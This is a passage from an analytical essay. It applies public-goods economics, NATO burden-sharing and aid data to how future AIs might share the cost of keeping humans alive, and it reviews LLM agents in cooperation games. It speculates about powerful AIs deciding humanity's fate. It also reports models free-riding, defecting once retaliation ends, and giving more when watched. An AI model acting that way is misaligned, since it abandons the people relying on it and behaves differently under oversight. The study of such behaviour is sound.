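The pairs also show how much humans might lose if the keener AI could refuse first. In Varian's model, a keener player who moves first gives nothing, the other gives 6, and the total falls by 60%. The actual total was 10.2, about 29% below the 14.3 that pairs gave when both players chose at the same time. If AIs behaved like these players, refusing first would do less damage than the model implies.

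In another version of the game, the less keen player would have put in only 2 tokens alone, so the keener player had nothing to gain by refusing to contribute. Gächter and colleagues found that the theory worked best in this version when the keener player went first. That player paid for nearly everything and earned 1,164 points, against a prediction of 1,150. The second player could see that the money was already there and added little.

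Fairness made so little difference in this case because a keener player who went first could get help only out of gratitude, and second movers rarely rewarded generous first movers, although they did punish stingy ones. For the same reason, if one AI visibly sets aside enough for humans, the other AIs might contribute almost nothing, even if they had human-like ideas about fairness.

It is also unclear whether a player who could gain by refusing first would do so. Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka compared theory with an experiment in which two donors with unequal incomes decided how much to give and when. The amounts they gave fitted the theory, but their timing did not.

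### Moving money between members

Warr's neutrality theorem implies that total giving stays the same when money moves between people who all give before and after. Chan, Mestelman and colleagues (1996), in *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions*, tested the model with groups of three who played for 15 rounds. Some groups had one rich member and two poor ones, while in others everyone had the same income. A player who kept $x_i$ tokens when the group gave $G$ in total earned

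$$x_i + G + x_i G$$

Under this rule, a player with $w_i$ tokens whose partners give $G_{-i}$ earns most by giving

$$g_i = \frac{w_i - G_{-i}}{2}$$

or nothing if that is negative. This is Varian's formula for an actor with a concern of 50%. The players were therefore in the position of AIs that would spend half of everything they own on humans, and neutrality covers a wide range of transfers between such AIs.

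The groups behaved as the model predicts, including by giving more when incomes became unequal enough. A later account by Chan, Mestelman and Muller reports that group totals also fitted the neutrality theorem when the experimenters redistributed endowments among contributors. Individually, however, players with low incomes gave more than the model predicts and players with high incomes gave less.

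Each group in the 1996 experiment kept the same distribution throughout, so nobody gained or lost income. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment in Montpellier that moved tokens between group members. Its 128 players were in groups of four, and each group had 80 tokens a round. In equal groups each member had 20, and in unequal groups two had 15 and two had 25. After ten rounds, the experimenters announced ten more and switched half the groups from one distribution to the other. The remaining groups kept the same distribution, which showed whether restarting the game made a difference by itself.

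Each player did best by keeping 13 tokens and giving the rest, whatever the others gave. Players with 15, 20 and 25 tokens should have given 2, 7 and 12, and a player who gained or lost 5 tokens should have given 5 more or 5 fewer. The players faced a simpler problem than the AIs would, because no player had to work out how the others would respond.

| Change in average gift, in tokens | Predicted | Equal to unequal | Unequal to equal |
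|---|---|---|---|
| Players who gained 5 tokens | +5 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Players who lost 5 tokens | −5 | −4.5 | −3.7 |

Players adjusted in the right direction but not by enough. The researchers suggest that people started from what they had been giving and stopped adjusting once they reached an amount that seemed reasonable. Average gifts were also higher than the predicted 7 tokens throughout, ranging from 8.5 to 10.1.

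The difference between group totals before and after the change was small enough to be due to chance, so the researchers concluded that the theorem held for groups. The result makes a large effect unlikely, but with only eight groups of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few per cent. The adjustments in the table imply that total giving fell by about 10% when incomes became unequal and by about 6% when they became equal. Giving tends to decline with repetition, which may explain part of these falls.

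In *The trade-off between welfare and equality in a public good experiment*, Rouaix, Figuières and Willinger (2012) found that redistribution did matter: making incomes unequal left players better off overall, because the rich increased their gifts by more than the poor reduced theirs. This agrees with the theory of de Meza and colleagues that inequality can raise the contributors' total welfare, but it is hard to reconcile with the fall in giving in the other experiment.

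Poorer players gave more than predicted both in Montpellier and in Chan's groups. Some of this extra giving may be error, so it may not show that weak AIs would help more than the model predicts. A player predicted to give 2 of 15 tokens can give at most 2 too few but up to 13 too many, so random mistakes raise the average. A player predicted to give 12 of 25 can err about equally in either direction, and the richer players in Montpellier did give roughly the predicted amount.

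The gaps in wealth were also small. The richest player in Montpellier had 1.7 times as much as the poorest, while A has eighteen times as much as B in the example where A pays for everything. The experiments don't cover weak concern either. When concern is weak, the neutral range is so narrow that a transfer as large as the one in Montpellier would change who contributes.

### Strong and weak volunteers

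When a group needs only one member to act, the strong player, who gives up least by acting, holds back most often in the mixed equilibrium. Diekmann's players did not behave this way.

Later experiments found similar results. In one, players with a low cost of volunteering did so about 92% of the time, and those with a high cost did so 6.5% of the time. In the mixed equilibrium for two players, by contrast, the low-cost player would volunteer 40% of the time and the high-cost player 80%. If AIs behaved like the people in this experiment, the one that could save humans most easily would usually do so.

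The strong player sometimes fails to act, though, after the weak player has learned to rely on it. If the two players chose independently at the observed rates, neither would volunteer in about 8% of rounds, compared with 12% in the mixed equilibrium. People in a laboratory can do better in the next round, but humans would not get a next round if nobody saved them.

Diekmann conjectured that people are more likely to settle on the strong player acting when that outcome is *risk dominant*, roughly the safer bet for players who don't know what the others will do. Suppose again that human survival is worth 100 to each of two AIs, and that A gives up 10 by acting and B gives up 50. A loses 90 if it wrongly relies on B and only 10 if it acts needlessly, so acting is much safer for A. B loses 50 from either mistake. The outcome in which A acts is therefore risk dominant.

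Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues (2019) re-examined the conjecture with new experiments in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*. They found that players did not necessarily settle on the strong player acting, even when that outcome was risk dominant. A clear difference in what the AIs would give up makes it more likely that the right one acts, but humans could not count on it.

The same problem comes up when someone has to punish a wrongdoer and one punisher is enough. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, studied this with the volunteer's dilemma. When everyone gives up the same amount by punishing, each may expect someone else to do it. Having one strong member in the group helps to overcome this. For the same reason, if an AI attacked the humans' farms and any one of several other AIs could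 stop it, humans might be safer if one of those other AIs was clearly the strongest.

The strong member may end up doing the job permanently. People with equal costs tend to take turns volunteering when they play the game repeatedly. If one player has a lower cost than the rest, that player tends to volunteer every time and earns less than the others. Olson described the same pattern when he wrote of the small exploiting the great.

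### Which public good a group chooses

Most of these experiments have a single public good, but AIs might disagree about what kind of human survival to support. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated selection of collective action*, studied groups that could fund only one of several projects. They put 240 players in groups of four, and each group played 12 rounds. Each group's members had 220 tokens between them, and a project produced nothing unless it received at least 132.

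In the groups that most closely resemble the AIs, the members had 34, 48, 62 and 76 tokens, and each had a different favourite project. These groups reached the threshold in 57% of rounds. In about 96% of those successes, they funded the richest member's favourite.

The richest member had this influence without having to buy it. In the first round, the three poorer members together gave 42 tokens to the richest member's favourite project and 23 to the next most popular, even though players could not talk to one another. Corazzini and colleagues think people chose the richest member's favourite because they expected everyone else to. When members had equal endowments but different favourites, no project stood out, and groups succeeded in only 34% of rounds. Once a group had succeeded with one project, it almost never switched to another.

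The richest member also contributed the most. In the groups that succeeded most often, the richest member gave an average of 62 of their 76 tokens, and the poorest gave 24 of their 34. After these contributions, the richest member did not earn more than the others by a statistically significant amount.

A powerful AI might influence what happens to humans in the same way, even if other AIs contribute most of the resources. Suppose A wants to keep a small, carefully managed reserve of humans, while B and C prefer billions of free people. If no AI had enough resources to bring about either outcome alone, and each was willing to support whichever the others supported, they might all settle on A's reserve simply because A is the most powerful.

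However, the players gave up very little by compromising. A successful project was worth 171 points to a member if it was their favourite and 159 if it was someone else's, a difference of only 7%. B and C would have much less reason to follow A if they thought the reserve was barely better than extinction. The richest player's influence also depended on the threshold. Even that player, with 76 tokens, could not fund a project alone. An AI that could fund its preferred version of human survival alone would not have to follow anybody.

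## What happened when one state paid most of the cost

NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, has shared the cost of a public good among very unequal members since 1949. If fear of American retaliation keeps an enemy out of Germany, it also keeps the enemy out of Belgium, whether or not Belgium helped pay. Alliance treaties seldom specify how members will share the cost. Each ally sets its own defence budget, much as each AI in the voluntary-contribution model chooses how much to give.

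### NATO in the 1960s

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) predicted that larger allies would spend a larger *share* of their income on defence than smaller ones. Suppose two allies have the same income per head and the same tastes, but one has twice as many people. If both spend 4% of their income on defence, the larger ally values another tank twice as much, because the tank protects twice as many of its people. The tank costs them both the same, so either the larger ally will want to buy more or the smaller one will want to buy less.

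Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 allies by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of income each spent on defence. Allies with larger economies tended to spend a larger share. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49 for 1964 and 0.64 for 1960. If size made no difference, chance would produce correlations this high less than one time in twenty. The pattern remained when Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for income per head, so it did not arise just because richer populations could afford more.

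Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 and the second-highest share, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO, and no ally would fight that war for it. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation rises to 0.73.

NATO allies also paid jointly for depots and pipelines, with each covering an agreed percentage of the bill. An ally couldn't leave new facilities entirely to the others, and it got each one for a fraction of the price. Olson had recommended this kind of cost-sharing. Here the pattern reversed, and larger allies paid a smaller share of their income, with a correlation of −0.54.

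The contrast still exists. The 2025 figures come from NATO's *The Secretary General’s Annual Report 2025* (2026), except those for the joint funds, which come from CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

| American share of | 1960 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The allies' combined income | 63% | 52% |
| Their military spending | 74% | 60% |
| Jointly funded costs | 37% | 15% |

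Cost-sharing is probably only part of the explanation. The depots and pipelines were in continental Europe and became the property of their host countries, so the smaller allies had their own reasons to pay. The joint funds are also tiny compared with national budgets, at about €4.6 billion in 2025.

Olson and Zeckhauser found weaker signs of the same pattern in the United Nations. Among 97 members, those with larger economies tended to come closer to paying their full quotas, with a correlation of 0.40.

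None of these tests can separate the effect of power from the effect of concern. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that many observers thought anti-communism was strongest in the richest NATO countries, which were also mostly the largest. The United States might have spent 9% of its income because it was big or because it was unusually worried about the Soviet Union. Their model predicts that either size or concern would make an ally carry more than its share. For the AIs, this is the difference between A and B, so the NATO figures from the 1960s don't help distinguish them.

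### Why the pattern faded and came back

The correlation did not last. Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* reviews several studies that repeated the test for later years. Bruce Russett found that the correlation was already declining after 1961, and others found almost no correlation after 1966. The paper's own figures show hardly any sign of it between 1999 and 2009, but it began to return in 2010. According to Kim and Sandler's *NATO at 70* (2020), large allies were clearly paying a disproportionate share of the cost again between 2011 and 2017.

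*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) attributes the change to the kind of defence the allies were buying. Until 1967 NATO relied on the threat of a massive nuclear strike. American missiles could deter an attack on fifteen allies as well as on one, so a small ally lost little by spending nothing. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", under which it would meet an attack with ordinary forces and escalate only if it had to. A division that guards the Norwegian border can't also guard the Turkish one, and an ally with weak forces might invite an attack on itself, so each ally now had a selfish reason to pay for its own defence.

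If that is right, each ally's spending should have followed its own benefits. Researchers estimated an ally's benefit by averaging its shares of NATO's income, population and exposed borders. By this rough measure, burdens matched benefits in most of the years they tested from 1965 to 1999. Sandler and Shimizu found that burdens stopped matching benefits after 2002, when NATO was fighting in Afghanistan and had admitted many new members. A stable Afghanistan would benefit every ally, including those that sent no troops.

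Something similar could happen with AIs. An AI whose power stations depended on human engineers would protect those engineers whatever A did, because A's spending elsewhere would not keep those stations running. The AI with the largest isolation purchase would then bear less of the burden of protecting humans. But the AI that depended on the engineers would have no such reason to protect anyone else.

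A rank correlation also gives Luxembourg the same weight as the United States. When the correlation falls to zero, large allies no longer spend a bigger share of income than small ones, but the largest may still supply most of the alliance's strength. The United States supplied most of it in every period these studies cover.

### Did allies pay more when they doubted the United States?

In the model, a free-riding actor starts contributing when the largest contributor stops. Since 2025, NATO has come closer to testing this than at any time in its history. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an alliance whose members no longer agree on the Russian threat and whose leading power has threatened the territory of another member, Canada. ICDS (2026) reported that in July 2026 President Trump avoided answering a direct question about whether the United States would help its allies if they were attacked.

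The other allies have increased their spending. Canada and the European allies together spent 1.4% of their income on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025 (NATO, 2026). Their share of all NATO spending rose from 30% in 2021 to 41% in 2025 and is expected to reach 43% in 2026, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis of NATO's figures by the Estonian think tank ICDS.

The timing does not fit a simple story of replacement, though. CSIS calculates that these allies raised their spending by 33% in the eight years to 2022, after allowing for inflation, and by 54% in the three years after Russia invaded Ukraine. Spending rose about 20% in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and about 20% again in 2025. NATO's estimates for 2026 imply a rise of 11%, so growth did not speed up as the doubts grew. But governments take time to change their budgets, and the allies' promise in June 2025 to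 spend 5% of national income on defence and security runs to 2035, so a response could still come.

US spending dipped slightly in 2025, according to DW, but over the three years from 2022 it rose by nearly $59 billion, more than any other ally's. So the Europeans weren't just making up for American cuts. When all the allies spend more at once, the likelier cause is that they are all more worried. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for this, arguing that countries in extreme danger may not cut back when an ally gives more. They pointed out that Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised.

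Geography also helps explain which allies increased their spending most. Poland spent 4.3% of its income on defence in 2025, Lithuania 4.0%, Latvia 3.7% and Estonia 3.4%. All four border Russia and spent a larger share than the United States, at 3.2%. France and Italy spent about 2%. Repeating Olson and Zeckhauser's test on NATO's figures for 31 allies gives a correlation of 0.01 between the size of an economy and its defence share, compared with 0.23 for the 27 members with armed forces in 2014. Concern now explains an ally's effort much better than size does. Size still determines how much money a given share provides, so the United States spent 25 times as many dollars as Poland despite its lower share.

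(Denmark nearly tripled its share between 2014 and 2025. Trump has threatened to take Greenland, which is Danish territory, so Denmark may not be arming only against Russia. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that allies who distrust one another might well end up with larger forces.)

Many allies also seem to have been aiming for the agreed minimum, which was 2% of income in 2025. DW lists ten that reported spending between 2.00% and 2.05% that year, although NATO's later figures, in the ICDS analysis, put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below 2% after all. These allies were spending as little as they could to meet a target they had negotiated. Their spending would not have clustered like this if each had chosen the budget it liked best, taking the others' budgets as given. The voluntary-contribution model does not include such targets, but they may be a practical way for AIs to get more protection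 for humans than each would choose to provide.

Observers disagree about whether American pressure caused the increase. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared presidents' public statements with allies' budgets and concluded that criticism was at best ineffective. Allies' domestic conditions, such as economic growth and unemployment, predicted their spending better. But Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official, told Fox News that the invasion woke the allies up and Trump then "added fuel to the fire". The study appeared before Trump's second term, when American pressure went beyond complaints to more serious threats.

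Olson and Zeckhauser would have expected the threats to fail. Everybody knew that if the United States stopped defending Europe and the Soviet Union then won, the money saved would be of little use. Carnegie similarly argues that Europeans who would rather not change can keep putting it off today because the United States has neither left NATO nor suspended its membership.

But the argument assumes that the allies are sure the United States cares about Europe. If they think it might not mind losing Europe, they can believe its threat to leave. Similarly, if the other AIs began to suspect that A was losing interest in humans, they might set aside more resources for humans before A had cut its own contribution. Humans could then have more protection for a while than they had when everyone trusted A. The rise in allied defense spending since 2022 is consistent with this, but Russia's invasion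 of Ukraine came first and would explain most of the increase.

### Does the world economy need a leader?

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made the strongest historical case that one actor's willingness can decide the outcome. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Doing so meant keeping a market open for goods that nobody else would buy, continuing to lend abroad when private lenders stopped, and lending to banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914. By 1929 it was still willing but no longer had the means, and the United States, which did, was unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs a single country to stabilise it.

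The United States had the power to act but not enough concern to use it, while Britain was concerned but too weak. A and B were in the same position in the earlier case where humans needed 7 units and A's concern was 0.1%. Political scientists came to call the wider idea *hegemonic stability theory*. It predicts that cooperation will decay when the leading state declines.

Snidal (1985), in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory*, objected that the prediction follows only if the other states cannot act together. A leader's decline can turn a privileged group into an intermediate one, as happened to P, Q and R when their values became more even. No state will then pay the whole cost alone, but two or more can still gain by sharing it.

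Snidal argues that the leader's decline could even help. While the leader is certain to support the system alone, the others have no reason to contribute. Once it won't, they have to choose between contributing and losing the system, and they are now big enough for their contributions to matter. So a world in which B and C have gained on A might be good for humans, if B and C can make an agreement and keep to it.

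Snidal also doubted that the leader always supports the others at its own expense. A country can keep another's goods out with a tariff, so open trade is not a pure public good. And a leader strong enough to run the system may be strong enough to exploit smaller states by making them pay for it. An AI with 900 of 1,000 units might not spend any of its own on human survival if it could tax B and C instead.

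The history doesn't settle the argument. Between the 1930s and the late 1940s the United States became both far more powerful and far more willing to lead, so we can't tell from its example which change mattered. Trade stayed fairly open when the country's share of the world economy later shrank, which supports Snidal's view. But the United States was still the largest economy by a wide margin, so a defender of Kindleberger could argue that the world still had a leader.

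### What other donors did when American aid stopped

Foreign aid is a public good among donors to the extent that they all want poor countries to be healthier and richer, whoever pays. Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1960 larger donors tended to give a bigger share of their income, with a correlation of 0.77 between size and share. For 1962 the correlation was 0.44, which could have been chance among only 12 donors. Olson and Zeckhauser suspected that donors also gave for private reasons, since many directed their money to their former colonies.

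In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and by July it had closed USAID, the agency that managed much of it. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated in *Financing Global Health 2025* that American health aid would fall by 67% that year, or more than $9 billion. It expected worldwide health aid to drop from about $50 billion to $39 billion. These were mid-year estimates based largely on announced budgets, so the final amounts may differ.

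The model predicts that donors who still care will make up part of such a loss. According to the same estimates, the next-largest government donors also cut their health aid, Britain by about $800 million, France by about $560 million and Germany by about $300 million. Together, these cuts added about $1.7 billion to the gap.

These cuts were not free riding, because the largest giver was giving much less than before. They had also begun earlier. The OECD, which collects aid figures from rich countries, reported in 2025 that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had all reduced their total aid in 2024, for the first time in nearly thirty years. Governments were short of money and had found other uses for it. Free riding may still help explain why no other donor stepped forward afterwards, since each could hope that another would. Nobody can know what Britain would have done if American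 aid had continued, and it might have cut even more.

One of the other uses was defence. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for a larger military budget. So doubts about American support for one public good may have reduced European support for another, much as B moved resources from defence to food in the earlier example. If A suddenly stopped doing everything it did for humans, B's 5 units would have to cover all of it, and they could be far too few even if they might look like enough for any single need.

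Countries that had been receiving the aid replaced some of it themselves. Nigeria's parliament, for example, added $200 million to the country's health budget in February 2025. Humans might likewise replace part of what an AI withdrew, but only if they still owned resources such as farms and power stations.

States differ from the actors in the model in ways that could push the result in either direction. A government that gives aid to win influence in Kenya has no reason to replace American money in Malawi, but it may gladly take over a hospital that the United States has left if doing so wins the host government's goodwill. Ministers also answer to voters, who may turn against aid in several countries at the same time. If that happened, concern fell among all the donors together, and the other donors' failure to replace American money shows little about how they would have acted had they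 cared as much as before. Similar training could likewise lower concern in both A and B.

### Whether private gifts fall when governments give more

Relief charities offer a cleaner test because they receive both private gifts and government grants. The model predicts that private gifts will rise when grants are cut and fall when grants grow, the latter being an effect economists call *crowding out*.

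Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, followed 125 American relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. They compared each organisation with itself over time, so lasting differences between charities could not distort the result. They also allowed for changes in need and leadership, because a famine or an energetic new director can raise public and private giving together and hide any crowding out. They found little evidence that private gifts fell when governments gave more or when similar charities spent more. At the margin, donors seem to have given because they enjoyed giving.

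This fits badly with laboratory experiments, in which crowding out is often large, and with the 1930s, when private charity in the United States declined as public relief grew. Ribar and Wilhelm's theory explains how all of these results could be right. Suppose each of $N$ donors gives $c$ dollars less whenever everyone else, including the government, gives a dollar more. If the government then adds a dollar, private gifts fall by

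$$\frac{Nc}{1+(N-1)c}$$

With $c$ at one cent, a single donor gives one cent less when the government gives a dollar. A hundred such donors together give 50 cents less, and ten thousand give 99 cents less. Even a slight tendency to free ride cancels almost the whole grant if enough people share it.

But $c$ may change as the number of donors grows. When thousands of others already support a charity, a donor may care so little about one more dollar of help that the pleasure of giving is the only motive left. If ten thousand donors each cut back by a millionth of a dollar, the grant displaces only a cent of private money. Ribar and Wilhelm show that in very large groups crowding out should be either almost complete or almost absent, depending on how fast $c$ shrinks, so anything in between requires a coincidence.

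People who give for the sake of giving don't cut back when others contribute, but they don't make up for it when others stop. Someone who would send $50 to a relief charity whatever the government did will still send $50 after the government pulls out. A population of AIs that gave for this reason would provide steady support but wouldn't replace what other donors withdrew.

Three AIs would be closer to a small laboratory group than to the millions of people who support relief charities. In the voluntary-contribution model, an AI with a concern of 1% has a $c$ of 0.99, so it free-rides while another AI gives but steps in if that AI stops. We can't tell from the charity figures whether real AIs would behave this way, because each donor's gift was too small to visibly change the total.

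## Public-goods games played by AI agents

Researchers can also have AI systems play public-goods games. In a typical study, several copies of a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) read the rules, choose how much to give, and see what the others gave before choosing again. The points can't be exchanged for anything, and the instructions often don't state a goal. These games can show how a model plays for points, but they are very weak evidence about whether it would use any resources to help humans.

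### Fishing from a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested restraint rather than giving. Five copies of one model fished a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they left each month doubled, up to that limit, so each copy could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fishery collapsed.

They tested 15 models on this game and two equivalent ones about pasture and pollution, with five runs of each. GPT-4o did best, and its groups sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Most of the other models never did. The weaker models seemed unable to work out how their catches would affect later stocks. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last longer.

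The successful groups were also fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

### Do models that reason more give less?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of one model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens and joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. The experimenters multiplied the tokens given to each group by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven joined the same group, each token given returned only 0.23 tokens to the giver, so without sanctions a selfish player would give nothing.

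| Player | Trained to reason at length? | Average gift out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | – | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 |

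The reasoning models gave less, and o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. But these models all came from one company, OpenAI, and o3-mini gave more when it reasoned for longer. Most of the averages come from five runs, but those for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run.

Later studies give mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models and found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with and without extended reasoning, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that asking one small model, Qwen3-8B,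 to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

Both of these results come from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, though both do better if both cooperate. In Affonso's study, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people. It also changed between versions. OpenAI's small models went from 50% to 1.5% over successive releases, while Google's rose from 8% to 57%. (The strongest models faced only fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other, so some of the range may reflect their opponents.)

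In the tenth and last round, when nobody could retaliate any more, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, although it had cooperated more than half the time through the ninth. An AI that played like Gemini 3 Pro might support humans for years and then stop once no other AI could retaliate.

### Giving less when others give more

The voluntary-contribution model predicts that an AI will cut its gift when others give more. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a threshold good. Six players start with 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the gifts reach 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with a probability the players know. Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units.

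The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models, with ten games for each combination of conditions. In some games, a model played with copies of itself. In others, it played with five scripted partners that gave everything they had and so met the target without the model's help.

| Average gift out of 40 | With copies of itself | With partners who give everything | With copies, no risk of disaster | With copies, no risk, told only its own payoff matters |
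|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 20.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

A selfish player with such generous partners would give nothing, and Luna came closest to that. Haiku and Gemini also gave less than usual, but mostly because they stopped once the total reached 120. Qwen and Grok kept giving after that, when their gifts could no longer help anyone. The instructions didn't show the running total, so some of this waste may have come from bad arithmetic.

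So only Luna behaved much like B in the example where A pays for everything. An AI that behaved like Gemini would keep paying its usual share until humans were safe, even if A was going to pay anyway.

The models' contributions also depended very little on the risk. Haiku, Gemini, Luna and Qwen gave about 20 units whether a disaster was unlikely or certain, although a group earns more on average by giving nothing when the risk is below 50%. Haiku, Gemini and Luna usually identified the strategy that earned more when researchers asked them separately, but still gave the same amount. People do respond to risk. In the original experiment with these rules, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

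Contributing exactly enough was risky. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round and left the group 2 units short. Groups that habitually gave too much could absorb the loss. If human survival has a threshold, AIs that aim to meet it exactly could let humans die because of one small shortfall.

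An AI can also lose influence by giving. Within any one game, players who give less end up with more. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen, which tended to give less than the others in its group. At 90% risk, these groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because groups with more Gemini agents succeeded more often. So whether generous AIs lose influence to less generous ones may depend on how many AIs there are and which ones compete with each other.

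Newer and stronger models still show signs of free riding. In a game from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents must clean a river so that apples can grow for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning at a high rate, while GPT-6-Sol and several others cleaned less in later trials and earned less. They may have inferred from others' cleaning that the river didn't need their help.

### How wording and memory affect the results

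Adding one sentence to the instructions changed several models' behaviour in the game with a disaster. When there was no risk, Haiku gave 18 units under neutral instructions and almost nothing when the instructions added that only its own payoff mattered. Those 18 units protected nobody, so they look more like a habit of contributing an equal share than like concern.

Bin Tareaf compared small open models with people in a more standard public-goods game. Groups of four played for ten rounds, and each player received 20 points per round. Each point a player gave returned 0.4 points to every member of the group. Each model played 30 times. People typically start by giving about half of their points and end by giving about 15%.

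Eight of the eleven models with enough data started close to the human average, but none finished close to it. Seven gave more in the last round than in the first, three gave the same, and one gave less. This makes the first-round match less impressive, because the models may have been trained on accounts of how such experiments begin without having the motives that make people give less later.

Another of Bin Tareaf's tests supports that suspicion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the split. People often reject offers below about a third, although rejecting normally leaves both players with nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player got 40 points for rejecting, which makes any smaller offer worth rejecting. Only one of the twelve models rejected nearly all offers below 40 and accepted those of 40 or more.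 Another started rejecting offers of up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37, as if it had memorized the human cut-off instead of calculating a new one.

Even the layout of the instructions affected how much one model gave. Describing an agent's character in a table instead of a sentence raised the model's gifts by 21% of its endowment. A result from one model with one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about AIs in general.

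The models also enforced giving differently from people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that every model rewarded others more often than it punished them, while people did the reverse. In Bin Tareaf's games, the option to punish lowered final gifts for four of the nine models with enough data. If AIs behaved like those four, giving them ways to penalise free riders could leave humans with less.

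Researchers can try to distinguish strategic generosity from concern for others by varying whether a model's choices are public. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GLM 5.3 gave more to models unlike itself when its choices were public, so some of its generosity was probably strategic. Publicity made little difference to how much Claude Fable 5.1 gave. But the recipients were other AI models, and an AI that was generous to them might not be generous to humans.

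### Games with unequal players

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than the rest. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. As in the fishing game, the money left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original $120. Each agent earned a point for every $3 it took and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. In one version, a "king" chose last and could take everything that remained, while the others could take at most $30 each.

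GPT-5, GPT-4o and several other models sustained the pool in all five runs when the four agents were equal. Adding a king reduced the pool's survival rate by an average of 73% across eleven models. The pool tended to collapse sooner in models whose dominant agents took a larger share of what remained, with a correlation of −0.86. Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool.

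The correlation probably overstates the king's influence. The other three agents were copies of the same model, so a greedy king usually had greedy subjects. GPT-5's results also don't fit the correlation well. In a milder version, where the dominant agent still moved last but could take no more than $30, GPT-5 took 37% of what the others left, and the pool survived every run. As king, GPT-5 took almost the same share on average, but the pool collapsed after about four rounds. Either the other agents took more or one very large grab caused the collapse.

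Still, the experiment fits the earlier point that a powerful AI can decide whether humans survive by taking what they need, even if it contributes nothing. It doesn't show whether such an AI would contribute to protecting them.

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of GPT-4o-mini $20, $50 and $80 and let each decide how much to contribute. The agents gave an average of 35%, 42% and 44% of their money, or about $7, $21 and $35. The richest agent held 53% of the money and made 56% of the contributions, so the poorer two didn't leave the cost to it. When all three agents had $80, they gave 63%, so the richest agent gave less when its partners were poorer. Rich people in the equivalent human experiment did the same.

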